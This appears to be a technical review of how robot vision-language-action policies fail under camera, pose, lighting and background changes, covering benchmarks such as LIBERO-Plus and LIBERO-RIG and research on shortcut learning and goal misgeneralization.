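- camera: they moved the third-person camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turned it on the spot by 2° to 10°
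- starting pose: they changed the arm's joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 before the task began, presumably in radians (about 6° to 29°)
- sensor noise: they blurred the images, or added simulated fog or the distortion of textured glass
- object layout: they added distractors from a set of 416 objects, or moved and turned the target
- lighting: they changed its colour or direction, the strength of highlights, or whether objects cast shadows
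- language: they had a language model reword the instruction
- background: they gave the surroundings or the work surface a new texture

The table shows success rates for five of the policies and the average drop for all ten. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several movements at once. Fei and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. π0 and π0-FAST are predecessors of π0.5.

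| Factor changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST | Average drop, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% | – |
| Camera | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 62 points |
| Starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 60 points |
| Sensor noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 30 points |
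| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 30 points |
| Language | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 25 points |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 23 points |

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose did similar damage on average, but the damage from moving the camera varied much more, from 19 points for π0-FAST to 91 for UniVLA. Every policy lost at least 44 points with a new starting pose. The four policies that Fei and colleagues describe as having only a third-person view all lost more when the camera moved, while π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and two close relatives of OpenVLA-OFT lost more when the starting pose changed.

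Earlier studies provide little evidence about changes to the arm's starting pose, which neither Xie and colleagues nor THE COLOSSEUM tested. A new starting pose is hard for a policy trained by imitation because, as with a displaced object, the arm may need a movement that occurs in none of the demonstrations. The wrist camera's first images are also unfamiliar.

The averages give extra weight to the weaknesses of one design, because five of the ten policies belong to the OpenVLA family. They also depend on the size of the changes, as Xie and colleagues' results did. Doubling the camera's usual distance moves it much further than the 2.5 cm shift in Factor World's main ranking, though Fei and colleagues call their perturbations modest.

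Rewording the instruction did little harm, partly because some policies ignored the instruction anyway. Layout changes also had a relatively mild effect, but that result combines added distractors, which several policies tolerated well, with displaced targets, which did more damage.

### Why new lighting ruined some policies and barely affected others

When the lighting changed, OpenVLA lost 72 points, Nora lost 57 and WorldVLA lost 50. These three policies receive only third-person images. OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a wrist camera, lost 11 points.

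Fei and colleagues tested how much the wrist camera contributes by replacing camera images with black frames. When they blacked out only the third-person view, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, so the wrist view alone contained enough information for many of the tasks. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every view, which shows that the policies were not just replaying a memorised motion.

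Fei and colleagues conclude that new lighting mainly affects the third-person view, while the wrist camera's close-up of the object stays fairly stable. The OpenVLA-OFT results support this, since the version with a wrist camera lost 11 points under new lighting and the version without one lost 27.

However, the wrist camera can explain only part of the pattern. OpenVLA and the second version of OpenVLA-OFT both lack one, yet OpenVLA lost 45 more points. Something else must also protect OpenVLA-OFT, perhaps the way it predicts movements or its training on LIBERO.

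The blackout test shows that a policy can often manage with the wrist view alone, but not that new lighting leaves this view unchanged. A red lamp, for example, tints the can in both cameras' images. Researchers could test the explanation directly in a simulator by changing the lighting in only one camera's image.

### Which camera positions go with success?

Fei and colleagues moved only the third-person camera, so their results do not show what happens when the wrist camera moves. *RoboLab* tested both cameras. It took policies trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings, and ran them in a realistic simulator without any training there. Its scene-change tests used two simple tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

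| Change to the scene | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Four lighting changes | 90–100% | 70–100% | 0–70% |

Moving the wrist camera harmed the performance of all three policies more than moving the external camera did. This may be partly because the wrist camera is closer to the objects. A sideways shift of 2 cm changes the direction to an object by almost 6° if the object is 20 cm away, but by only about 1° if it is one metre away.

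The success rates average over camera movements of many sizes. To find out how far a camera could move before the policy failed, the researchers used a form of Bayesian inference:

1. They moved the cameras by random amounts, let the policy attempt the task, and recorded whether it succeeded.
2. They reduced each camera's movement to one number by adding the distance in metres to the rotation in radians. A shift of 10 cm therefore counts as much as a turn of 5.7°.
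3. They trained a neural network to work backwards from the outcome to the camera positions. Given a success, it estimates how likely each displacement was.
4. They corrected for displacements that had come up more often than others by chance.
5. They drew 5,000 samples from the network for successful attempts and looked at where the displacements clustered.

In symbols, let θ be the displacement. Bayes' rule gives

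p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) p(θ).

The researchers assume all camera displacements are equally likely beforehand, so p(θ) is constant and the posterior is proportional to the success rate at each displacement. Samples clustered near zero mean the policy needed the camera close to its usual position, while evenly spread samples mean the camera's position made little difference.

The method measures how strongly a policy's success depends on the camera position, but not how often the policy succeeds, so the success rates are still needed. Suppose the wrist camera is near its usual position in half the attempts and far from it in the other half. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time when the camera is near and 20% when it is far will have 75% of its successes with the camera near. A weaker policy with success rates of 30% and 10% gives the same 75%.

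The samples clustered sharply near zero for the wrist camera with every policy, but spread over a wider range for the external camera. The 5,000 samples come from the trained network rather than new attempts, so they smooth the curves without adding evidence.

Using the same method, the researchers found that success was most likely when the objects were about half a metre from the robot's base. They attribute this to the arm's reach. A policy may therefore locate a displaced object correctly but still fail because the arm has difficulty reaching it.

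Only π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time in every lighting condition *RoboLab* tested. π0-FAST and π0 both succeeded 70% of the time in dim light, and π0 never succeeded with strong shadows or overexposed images. *RoboLab*'s summary omits these failures and describes the policies as robust, with 90 to 100% success across changes in shadow, colour and brightness.

The results also include no success rate for the two tasks in the unchanged scene, so it is unclear how much of π0's failure was due to the lighting. Even π0.5 succeeded in only 28% of attempts across the full benchmark of 120 tasks, so its scores on two easy tasks are little evidence of how well it handles new lighting in harder ones.

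### How the LIBERO-Plus benchmark works

Fei and colleagues turned their study into a benchmark. They began with 14,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks, 2,000 for each factor. They removed those that all or most of their policies had solved and balanced the rest across the types of change within each factor, which left 10,030. About 80% of the camera and noise variants remained, but only 57% of the lighting variants and 54% of the background variants.

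Each policy attempts every variant once, and its total score is the share it solves. Changes to camera, starting pose and noise make up 47% of the variants, while changes to lighting and background make up 22%, so the first group affects the total more.

The benchmark also divides the variants into five difficulty levels, according to how many of four reference policies solved them. All four solved the variants at level 1, and none solved those at level 5. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its newer policy had 80.4% success at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5, so the levels only partly predict which variants a new policy will fail.

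### Scores in late 2026

Several recent policies were trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations, but not on the benchmark's altered scenes, and then tested on the whole benchmark. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a module to OpenVLA-OFT that estimates which parts of the image matter for the task and weakens the rest, which raised the total score from 69.6% to 72.6%. Results improved for every factor, but the module does not teach the policy how to move the arm from an unfamiliar position, and success with new starting poses rose only from 31.9% to 33.7%.

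*NF-VLA* (2026) and *PLaW-VLA* (2026) report almost the same total as DIVA, but with different weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results for a stronger policy called ABot-M0, and *UNITAS* (2026) reports a higher total still:

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Lighting | Language | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
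| DIVA | 62.4% | 33.7% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 92.6% | 80.6% | 96.1% | 72.6% |
| NF-VLA | 57.0% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 96.9% | 64.8% | 87.4% | 72.6% |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5% | 73.5% | 55.2% | 89.9% | 93.1% | 75.7% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 90.2% | 79.1% | 94.9% | 83.9% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| UNITAS | 81.9% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 77.6% | 94.4% | 86.5% |

All six policies score lowest or second-lowest when the camera changes. They all score above 87% when the lighting or background changes. Scores vary most across policies when the starting pose changes, from 31.9% to 84.8%, so this change no longer breaks every policy as it did in 2025.

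Camera viewpoint and starting pose are also weak points for other policies. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a total of 82.5% and names these two as the areas that most need improvement. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a new starting pose lowered the policy's score by 36.5 points, more than any other factor. Leap-VLA is an exception on camera viewpoint, since it scored higher with moved cameras (77.2%) than overall (69.2%).

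UNITAS offers some evidence about why newer policies cope better. It represents camera images and arm motion in the same three-dimensional coordinates. UNITAS also reports tests in which parts of the policy were removed one at a time from a version that scored 85.7% overall. Removing the part that gives image features a position in space lowered the camera score from 79.1% to 66.7%. Removing the record of the arm's recent motion lowered the starting-pose score from 84.6% to 64.7%. In each case, no other factor's score fell as far.

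The camera and the starting pose therefore seem to need different remedies. The camera result agrees with THE COLOSSEUM, which found that policies tolerate camera movement better when they work in three dimensions. Like PerAct and RVT, the policy presumably needs the camera's new position after the camera moves.

Changing how a policy outputs movements can also help. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) redesigned only the last stage of a policy, which converts the network's internal features into arm movements. Most VLAs describe each movement along fixed axes, so reaching for a handle produces different numbers when the arm approaches from a new direction. The redesigned policy first selects a rotated set of axes, describes the movement along those, and then converts it back to the fixed axes. It succeeded 66.0% of the time with new starting poses and 69.7%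 with moved cameras, compared with 37.2% and 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT in Fei and colleagues' original study.

*StellaVLA* (2026) instead gives the policy a structured description of a demonstration along with the task. The policy averaged 85.1%, about 10 points more than StarVLA-OFT, a comparable policy. Its advantage was 23.5 points with moved cameras but only 0.1 points with new object layouts. According to the paper, this is because the steps of the task stay the same when the camera moves, but the positions in the demonstration no longer match the scene when the objects move.

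No policy leads on every factor. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports scores of 96.2% for starting poses and 91.2% for language, but only 60.9% for the camera and 58.4% for layout. Among the results in the table and those for ΔWAM and Yang and colleagues' policy, the best score is about 90% or higher for every factor except the camera, where it is 81.9%.

Some published totals are less reliable than the scores for individual factors. ΔWAM's published total is 87.8%, but with the benchmark's official number of variants per factor, its other results allow at most 83.4%, even if it had solved every noise variant. *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of mismatch for two other policies and recalculated their totals.

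*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports 95.8%, but this figure is not comparable with scores from the full benchmark. It apparently comes from only 120 variants, and the system includes an agent that consults video clips of demonstrations.

All these scores come from simulation. Feng and colleagues also tested DIVA on a real arm, where it completed more trials than OpenVLA-OFT in every task and condition. However, they changed only the tabletop and the distractors, not the two factors that lower scores the most in simulation.

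Policies trained on altered scenes should be compared separately. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) gives leaderboard figures for one, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues retrained. It succeeded 92.8% of the time with moved cameras, more than any policy in the table above, but only 30.3% of the time with new starting poses.

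## Why does a moved camera do so much damage?

When a camera moves, an object appears in a different part of the image even though the arm still has to reach the same place. If a camera one metre from a can turns by 5°, a policy that assumes the camera is fixed reaches about 9 cm to one side, which is further than many grippers open. Tests from 2026 match this explanation well for some policies. Others still work after larger turns, probably because they also use a wrist camera or guide the arm by where the gripper appears in the image.

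### How far does the arm miss?

Suppose a camera looks at a can from a distance d, and someone turns the camera on the spot by an angle θ. The can now appears where an object further to one side would have appeared in training. A policy that links each position in the image to one place on the counter will reach for that other place. It misses the can by

d tan θ.

| Camera turn | Miss at 0.5 m | Miss at 1 m |
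|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.7 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 5° | 4.4 cm | 8.7 cm |
| 10° | 8.8 cm | 17.6 cm |
| 25° | 23.3 cm | 46.6 cm |

The gripper of the simulated arm in *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens to 79 mm. A drinks can is about 66 mm wide, which leaves 6.5 mm to spare on each side. If the camera is 1 m from the can, turning it by less than half a degree shifts the can's apparent position by that much.

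The formula assumes that the can is in the middle of the view and that the miss is perpendicular to the line of sight. Cameras usually look at a counter from an angle, which can make the miss larger. If the line of sight meets the counter at 45°, tilting the camera by 5° shifts the can's apparent position by 11 to 14 cm along the counter.

The formula also assumes that the policy uses only this camera and never corrects its course, which is more doubtful. Most policies receive new images several times a second, usually with the gripper in view. When the camera turns, the gripper and the can shift together in the image, so a policy that steers the gripper towards the can could still reach it.

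If the camera instead swings around the centre of the table by an angle φ and keeps pointing at it, an object at the centre stays in the middle of the image. An object at a distance r from the centre appears to move by 2r sin(φ/2), or about 7 cm when r is 20 cm and φ is 20°. The direction from the gripper to the object also appears to turn by 20°, so even a policy that steers by the image would set off in the wrong direction.

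### Dim light and a turned camera on the same robot

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, tested one real-robot policy under new lighting and a new camera view. They recorded ten demonstrations of each task by remote control, trained the policy, and ran ten trials per task in each condition without further training. For the lighting test, they dimmed the room from about 300 to 27 lux, measured with a phone app. For the camera test, they rotated the view by about 13°.

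| Task | Usual scene | Dim light | Rotated camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 2/10 |
| Put a fruit in a basket | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| Press a button | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Push a ball to a goal | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| Sweep a cylinder past a line | 10/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| All tasks | 98% | 92% | 22% |

The policy failed three more times in 50 trials when the light was dimmed, which could easily be chance, and 38 more times when the camera was rotated, which is too many to be chance. However, the comparison covers only one level of darkness and one camera movement. The policy also worked from point clouds, whose shapes should change little in dimmer light.

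The results by task only partly fit the geometric account. Pressing a button and grasping a fruit need an accurate reach, and both failed every time. Sweeping a cylinder presumably tolerates a larger error, but closing a drawer should too, and it succeeded only twice.

This policy also receives a complete recorded demonstration as a guide while it works. In the camera test, that demonstration came from the new viewpoint too, so it showed how the new view related to the arm's movements. The policy evidently could not use this information, which it had never needed during training with a single camera view.

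### Faults that show in the images and faults that do not

LIBERO-RIG tests much smaller changes as well as large ones, and it changes only the robot's hardware and set-up. Cui and colleagues kept the LIBERO tasks unchanged and altered one of eleven settings at a time, at five levels of severity. Eight policies made 500 attempts for each combination of setting, level and group of tasks. A ninth policy attempted only one of the four groups.

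Cui and colleagues call a fault observable if it changes a camera image while the arm and objects stay still, as a twisted camera does. Latent faults leave such images unchanged and affect only how the arm carries out commands or its position readings. The table shows results at the middle level of severity, averaged over the eight policies, which succeeded 93.2% of the time with the usual set-up.

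| Setting | Visible in the images? | Change at the middle level | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the scene camera | Yes | Swung 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or further | 44.8% |
| Orientation of the scene camera | Yes | Twisted 10° on the spot | 59.6% |
| Position of the robot's base | Yes | Moved 5 cm and turned 10° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm frame | No | Commands rotated 10° about the vertical | 75.2% |
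| Field of view | Yes | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7% |
| Control rate | No | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table height | Yes | 4 cm higher or lower | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads | Only in close-up | 15% larger or smaller | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera mount | Yes | Twisted 4° and slid 1 cm | 89.0% |
| Strength of commands | No | 20% too strong or too weak | 90.8% |
| Reported arm position | No | Random errors of about 1 cm and 2° | 93.1% |

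At level 4, the worst change was sending 5 commands a second instead of 20, which reduced success to 15.3% because the arm moved much further on each command before it received the next. At level 5, the worst was rotating the commands by 25°, which reduced success to 27.9%. Swinging a scene camera around by 50° or twisting it by 25° reduced success to about 31%.

Objects leaving the camera's view cannot explain most of the camera failures. When Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations through the altered cameras, a goal object was out of sight in only about 5% of episodes. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23% with the camera swung around by 35°, although the goal objects stayed visible in every episode.

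Rotating the policy's commands tests the geometric account directly. The arm moves in a different direction from the one commanded, as it would if the calibration between camera and arm were wrong. The first image is the same as usual, so an unfamiliar view cannot cause the initial error. A 10° rotation still caused an 18-point drop, which shows that a wrong link between image and movement can cause failures by itself.

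Twisting the scene camera by 10° lowered performance by 34 points, nearly twice as much. The unfamiliar view may have done some additional harm, but the difference between the two drops does not measure that harm because the two errors displace the arm by different distances.

#### Which policies depend on the scene camera?

Policies varied very widely around the average for the twisted camera. With a 10° twist, π0.5 succeeded 93% of the time and Nora 13%. Part of the twist only rolls the image, but the rest would still make a policy with a fixed link between image positions and real positions miss by about 14 cm at a distance of 1 m. Nora, which receives no other camera view, behaves much as the formula predicts, so π0.5 must be using something else to succeed as often as it does.

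The wrist camera may be one reason. When Cui and colleagues twisted π0.5's wrist camera by 8° and slid it 2 cm, success dropped to 37%. This agrees with *RoboLab*'s finding that policies need this camera near its usual pose. The wrist camera looks like a minor factor in the table above mainly because the middle level tested there is only a 4° twist.

Having a wrist camera does not guarantee protection. X-VLA has one, but succeeded only 20% of the time with the scene camera twisted by 10°. Most of the other policies output the next small movement, while X-VLA outputs the position that the hand should reach. Because of this, rotating its commands had little effect, and it succeeded 96.8% of the time averaged over all five levels, against 97.6% normally. Each new command still points to the same goal, so the arm can correct its course. A moved camera can put the goal itself in the wrong place,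 and correcting course doesn't fix that. Cui and colleagues caution that X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data and in how many movements it plans at once.

The simple formula also gets one comparison wrong. For an object 20 cm from the centre of the workspace, swinging the camera around at the middle level should cause a smaller miss than twisting it on the spot, yet swinging did more damage. This would make sense if the policies steer by the image, since such policies can tolerate a turn on the spot better than a change of direction. Another possible explanation is that a camera in a new position shows different sides of the objects. The benchmark does not separate these explanations.

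Extra training on altered scenes helped when the scene camera moved, but not with the latent faults. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's changes averaged 78.7% with the scene camera in new positions, compared with 59.0% for the original. With rotated commands, the two versions scored 66.3% and 67.3%, respectively.

### Telling the policy where the camera is

If the broken link is the cause, a policy that knows the camera's new position should do better. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* tests this by attaching six numbers to every pixel. They describe the ray, or line of sight, that runs from the camera through that pixel into the robot's workspace:

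r = (d, p × d).

Here d is a unit vector along the ray, and p is any point on the ray, such as the centre of the camera. The choice of p makes no difference, because moving along the ray only adds a multiple of d to p, and d × d is zero.

When the camera turns on the spot, the can appears at a different pixel, but the line from the camera to the can stays the same, and so do the can's six numbers. When the camera moves sideways, the numbers describe a new line that still passes through the can. They do not specify how far along the line the can is, so the policy still has to estimate the distance from the images.

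The researchers trained three types of policy on six simulated tasks, with and without the ray numbers. They spread the cameras over a half-circle around the workspace, then tested the policies with cameras in new positions. They left out the wrist camera so it could not mask the effect. ACT and Diffusion Policy each made 1,500 attempts per setting, and SmolVLA, a small VLA, made 500. Diffusion Policy produces movements by starting with random ones and gradually removing the noise.

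| Policy | Average without rays | Average with rays | Smallest and largest gain on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25.4% | 35.3% | 1.0 and 27.0 points |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.3% | 27.9% | 0.4 and 22.0 points |
| SmolVLA | 31.3% | 43.1% | 2.8 and 34.8 points |

All 18 combinations of policy and task improved when the policy had information about the camera. The demonstrations were the same with and without this information, so the gains are good evidence that lacking it causes some of the failures. But even with it, the policies failed most of the time. Some test views were inherently difficult or ambiguous, and some tasks were hard from any angle.

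*Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* also compared two versions of each task. In one, the robot always stood in the same place relative to the table and floor. In the other, the researchers moved the robot on the table and the table on the floor. The ray numbers helped ACT more in the second version. The paper concludes that, without the ray numbers, policies trained with many cameras learn to infer the camera's pose from the background, and that this fails when the robot's position relative to the background changes.

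Policies that output small movements of the hand did best, and those that output absolute positions did noticeably worse, which fits X-VLA's results. This is because a small movement only has to go in roughly the right direction, while getting an absolute position right requires knowing exactly how the camera is positioned relative to the arm. The ray numbers helped with both types of output.

On a real UR5 arm, the ray numbers improved ACT and Diffusion Policy on all three tasks, with 21 attempts per setting. Diffusion Policy gained less because most of its failures came from imprecise movements. The researchers used printed markers to find each camera's pose, and a deployed robot would need a similar method. They did not test changing the camera's lens, which LIBERO-RIG also found harmful.

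### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Point clouds, which let PerAct and RVT tolerate moved cameras in THE COLOSSEUM, also rely on the camera's pose. *Benchmarking View-Invariance*, an undated student report from Brown University, tests policies in simulation as the camera moves further. It compares policies that use point clouds with policies that use ordinary images and one of several pretrained encoders. DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without labels, was the best of these encoders on the easiest camera changes.

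| Task and input | Usual camera | Up to 10° around the scene | 10–25° | 25–45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block, images | 100% | 96.5% | 63% | 69% |
| Lift a block, point cloud | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Stack blocks, images | 100% | 59% | 7% | 0% |
| Stack blocks, point cloud | 100% | 88% | 74.5% | 69% |

The camera also rolled slightly in these tests, and at the two larger ranges its height and distance changed too. The policies using images also had a wrist camera, but they still failed on the stacking task.

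Policies using point clouds clearly did better than image-based policies, but they received both depth measurements and the camera's pose, and the image-based policies received neither, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. Stacking with point clouds still became less reliable as the camera moved, even though the simulator supplied its exact pose. New gaps in the point cloud may matter more when the robot has to place one block on another.

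Shang and colleagues' robot also used point clouds, yet its success rate fell to 22%. They do not report recalibrating the camera after they moved it. If the policy still placed points according to the camera's old pose, the scene would have appeared rotated by 13° relative to the arm, and an object 1 m from the camera would have been about 23 cm out of place. That would explain why their result differs from the simulations, but confirming it would require repeating the test with a recalibrated camera.

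Ray numbers calculated from an outdated camera pose would mislead a policy in the same way.

### Describing movements along local axes

The policy that Yang and colleagues built, which describes movements along rotated axes, needs no camera pose. At each step their design, MCF-Proto, predicts the rotation R and combines 16 learned patterns into a small movement u along the rotated axes. Along the usual axes, the movement is

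Δx = R u.

However, the policy predicts R from the camera images. The design includes no signal that the camera has moved, so a new viewpoint could cause errors in R as well.

MCF-Proto did better than OpenVLA-OFT with moved cameras on LIBERO-Plus, but the differences on the other factors make it hard to credit the local axes for this gain:

| Factor changed | MCF-Proto | Difference from OpenVLA-OFT |
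|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | 66.0% | +28.8 points |
| Lighting | 98.3% | +12.5 points |
| Camera | 69.7% | +10.0 points |
| Sensor noise | 84.0% | +7.3 points |
| Object layout | 82.1% | +5.0 points |
| Background | 93.3% | +0.9 points |
| Language | 80.1% | −1.4 points |

The large gain for new starting poses fits the idea, since the arm then has to approach objects from unfamiliar directions. But the gain was larger for new lighting than for moved cameras, even though lighting does not change the geometry. MCF-Proto also uses a newer vision-language model than OpenVLA-OFT, which could explain the gains on several factors.

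Yang and colleagues removed parts of their design one at a time, but they report only overall averages, which match those for the unaltered LIBERO tasks. The policy scored 93.8% with an ordinary output stage, 94.7% with rotated axes alone, and 97.7% with the full design.

The angle between the demonstrated movement and the nearest of the three rotated axes was about 11° to 19° with the learned patterns, but 33° to 36° without them. Three perpendicular axes pointing in random directions would average about 32°, so without the patterns the rotation lined up with the movement no better than chance. To find out whether this alignment helps when the camera moves, researchers would have to run the same vision-language model with an ordinary output stage on the moved-camera tests.

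## How can a scene change show that a policy is following a cue?

A scene change can show that a policy is following a cue if the cue then points to one task, the instruction names another, and someone records which task the robot attempts. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Listening Becomes Easier* by swapping the camera views that had accompanied two simulated tasks in training. The policy π0 never completed the instructed task and attempted the other one in 99% of trials. SmolVLA failed in 90% of trials but never attempted the other task. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

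### Competent movement towards the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues described a well-known example of goal misgeneralization, or competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goal, in 2022. They trained a player in a platform game where the coin it had to collect always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the player still ran and jumped skilfully, but it often passed the coin and carried on to the far right. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so training never favoured one over the other. Shah and colleagues pointed out in the same year that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training signal rewards exactly what the designers want.

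A robot arm meets the definition when it moves competently but carries out the wrong task, such as lifting a water bottle when the instruction is "pick pepsi can". An arm does not meet it if it reaches for the can but closes its gripper 9 cm to the left because the camera has been turned. Both count as failures in a success rate, so the large drops that Fei and colleagues measured after moving the camera could consist of near misses, wrong tasks or a mixture of the two.

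### Crossing the cue with the task

To separate these cases, Gerigk and colleagues split what a policy receives into three parts. T is the task named in the instruction, U is the visual information needed to carry it out, and Z is a cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as the camera's viewpoint. In the training data, the task and the cue go together:

I_train(T; Z) > 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. Suppose half the demonstrations show the robot picking up a can, always filmed from the left, and the other half show it picking up a bottle, always filmed from the right. The mutual information is then 1 bit, which means the task can be identified from the view alone.

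The intended policy, π(A | U, T), chooses its action A from the relevant visual information U and the instruction T. A shortcut policy, π(A | U, Z), uses the cue Z instead of the instruction. The two can look equally competent in the training scenes, as can a policy that relies on the can and one that relies on the toaster beside it.

A crossed test uses the combinations of task and cue that training left out. If training paired task A with cue A and task B with cue B, the test pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. The policy has trained on both tasks and both cues, so only the combinations are new. The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the instructed task.

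Suppose that two policies each succeed in 20 of 100 crossed episodes:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the instructed task | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts the cue's task | 70 | 10 |
| Fumbles without attempting the cue's task | 10 | 70 |
| Shortcut rate | 70% | 10% |

Better grasping would help Policy 2, but it would mostly make Policy 1 do the wrong task more reliably.

A shortcut rate also needs a baseline. With only two tasks, a policy that chose at random would attempt the cue's task half the time without using the cue. Tests on the familiar, uncrossed combinations can rule this out. If Policy 1 attempts the right task in 95 of 100 such episodes, it is not choosing at random, and crossing the cue must have changed its choices.

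The shortcut rate counts attempts, not completed tasks, so it shows where the robot was heading but not how well it moved. In the swapped-view test, for example, Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl's location when it first closed.

### Views, backgrounds and coloured cups

The swapped-view test comes from Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They also describe three policies trained on a large mixture of robot datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently picked up a Coke can. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different datasets in the mixture. Something in the scene evidently outweighed the instruction, but Xing and colleagues do not identify which feature.

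They then built a controlled version on a real arm. They trained a π0 policy on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When the cameras were swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials.

People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour, such as reaching between the two objects, and 0 for trying to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The average was 0.6. With ten trials per condition, a policy choosing a bag at random might score close to that.

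Gerigk and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested both familiar and crossed combinations. Besides the two LIBERO tasks with different camera views, they used a second simulator in which a two-armed robot puts a cube on a mat to its left or right. In training, the background was brown for the left mat and white for the right. They trained each policy three times, and each trained policy made 80 attempts with crossed combinations in the view test and 40 in the background test.

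| Policy | Views: familiar pairs | Views: crossed pairs | Views: shortcut rate | Backgrounds: familiar pairs | Backgrounds: crossed pairs | Backgrounds: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, action module not pretrained | 34% | 4% | 17% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | – | – | – |
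| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 100% |

Four of the five policies tested with both cues followed the background every time. They had succeeded in at least 90% of familiar episodes, so they could do both tasks and were not choosing at random.

The three versions of SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations but behaved very differently, so the training data cannot be the only reason a policy follows a cue. π0 and π0.5 are much larger than SmolVLA, but their size did not protect them.

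π0.5 followed the view in every crossed episode, although it had coped well with a twisted scene camera in LIBERO-RIG. The two results are compatible. The standard LIBERO demonstrations do not pair each task with its own camera view, so a policy trained on them has no reason to use the view to choose a task.

The cue affected SmolVLA even though its shortcut rate, which counts only clear attempts at the wrong task, was zero. Its success fell by 52 points when the researchers crossed the views and by 93 points when they crossed the backgrounds, although it had trained on every task, view and background. The new combinations must have disrupted its movements in some other way, perhaps by drawing the arm towards a point between the two targets.

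Conversely, the shortcut can weaken while success stays at zero. When Xing and colleagues trained policies on more varied demonstrations, the policies first stopped doing the wrong task and only later began to succeed at the right one. Success rates alone would not have shown the first change.

On a real two-armed robot, Gerigk and colleagues trained policies to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, then asked for the reverse. SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of the reversed trials and never took the shortcut of following the trained pairing of color and side. The version with the older vision-language model succeeded in 57.5% and took the shortcut in 17.5%.

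The researchers then strengthened the cue by also placing a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration. SmolVLA's shortcut rate rose to 27.5%, and the older version's rose from 17.5% to 100%. Each result comes from one training run and 40 crossed trials, but the older version's increase is far too large to be due to chance variation between trials.

### Is a swapped view just a harder view?

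A policy might fail with swapped views simply because it handles new camera positions badly. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this on ten LIBERO tasks in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026). They trained the policy on five tasks viewed only from the left (10° to 25°) and five viewed only from the right (55° to 70°).

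| Test | Success | Did a task from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 68% | – |
| New view halfway between the two ranges | 22% | – |
| Views swapped between the groups | 0% | 73% |

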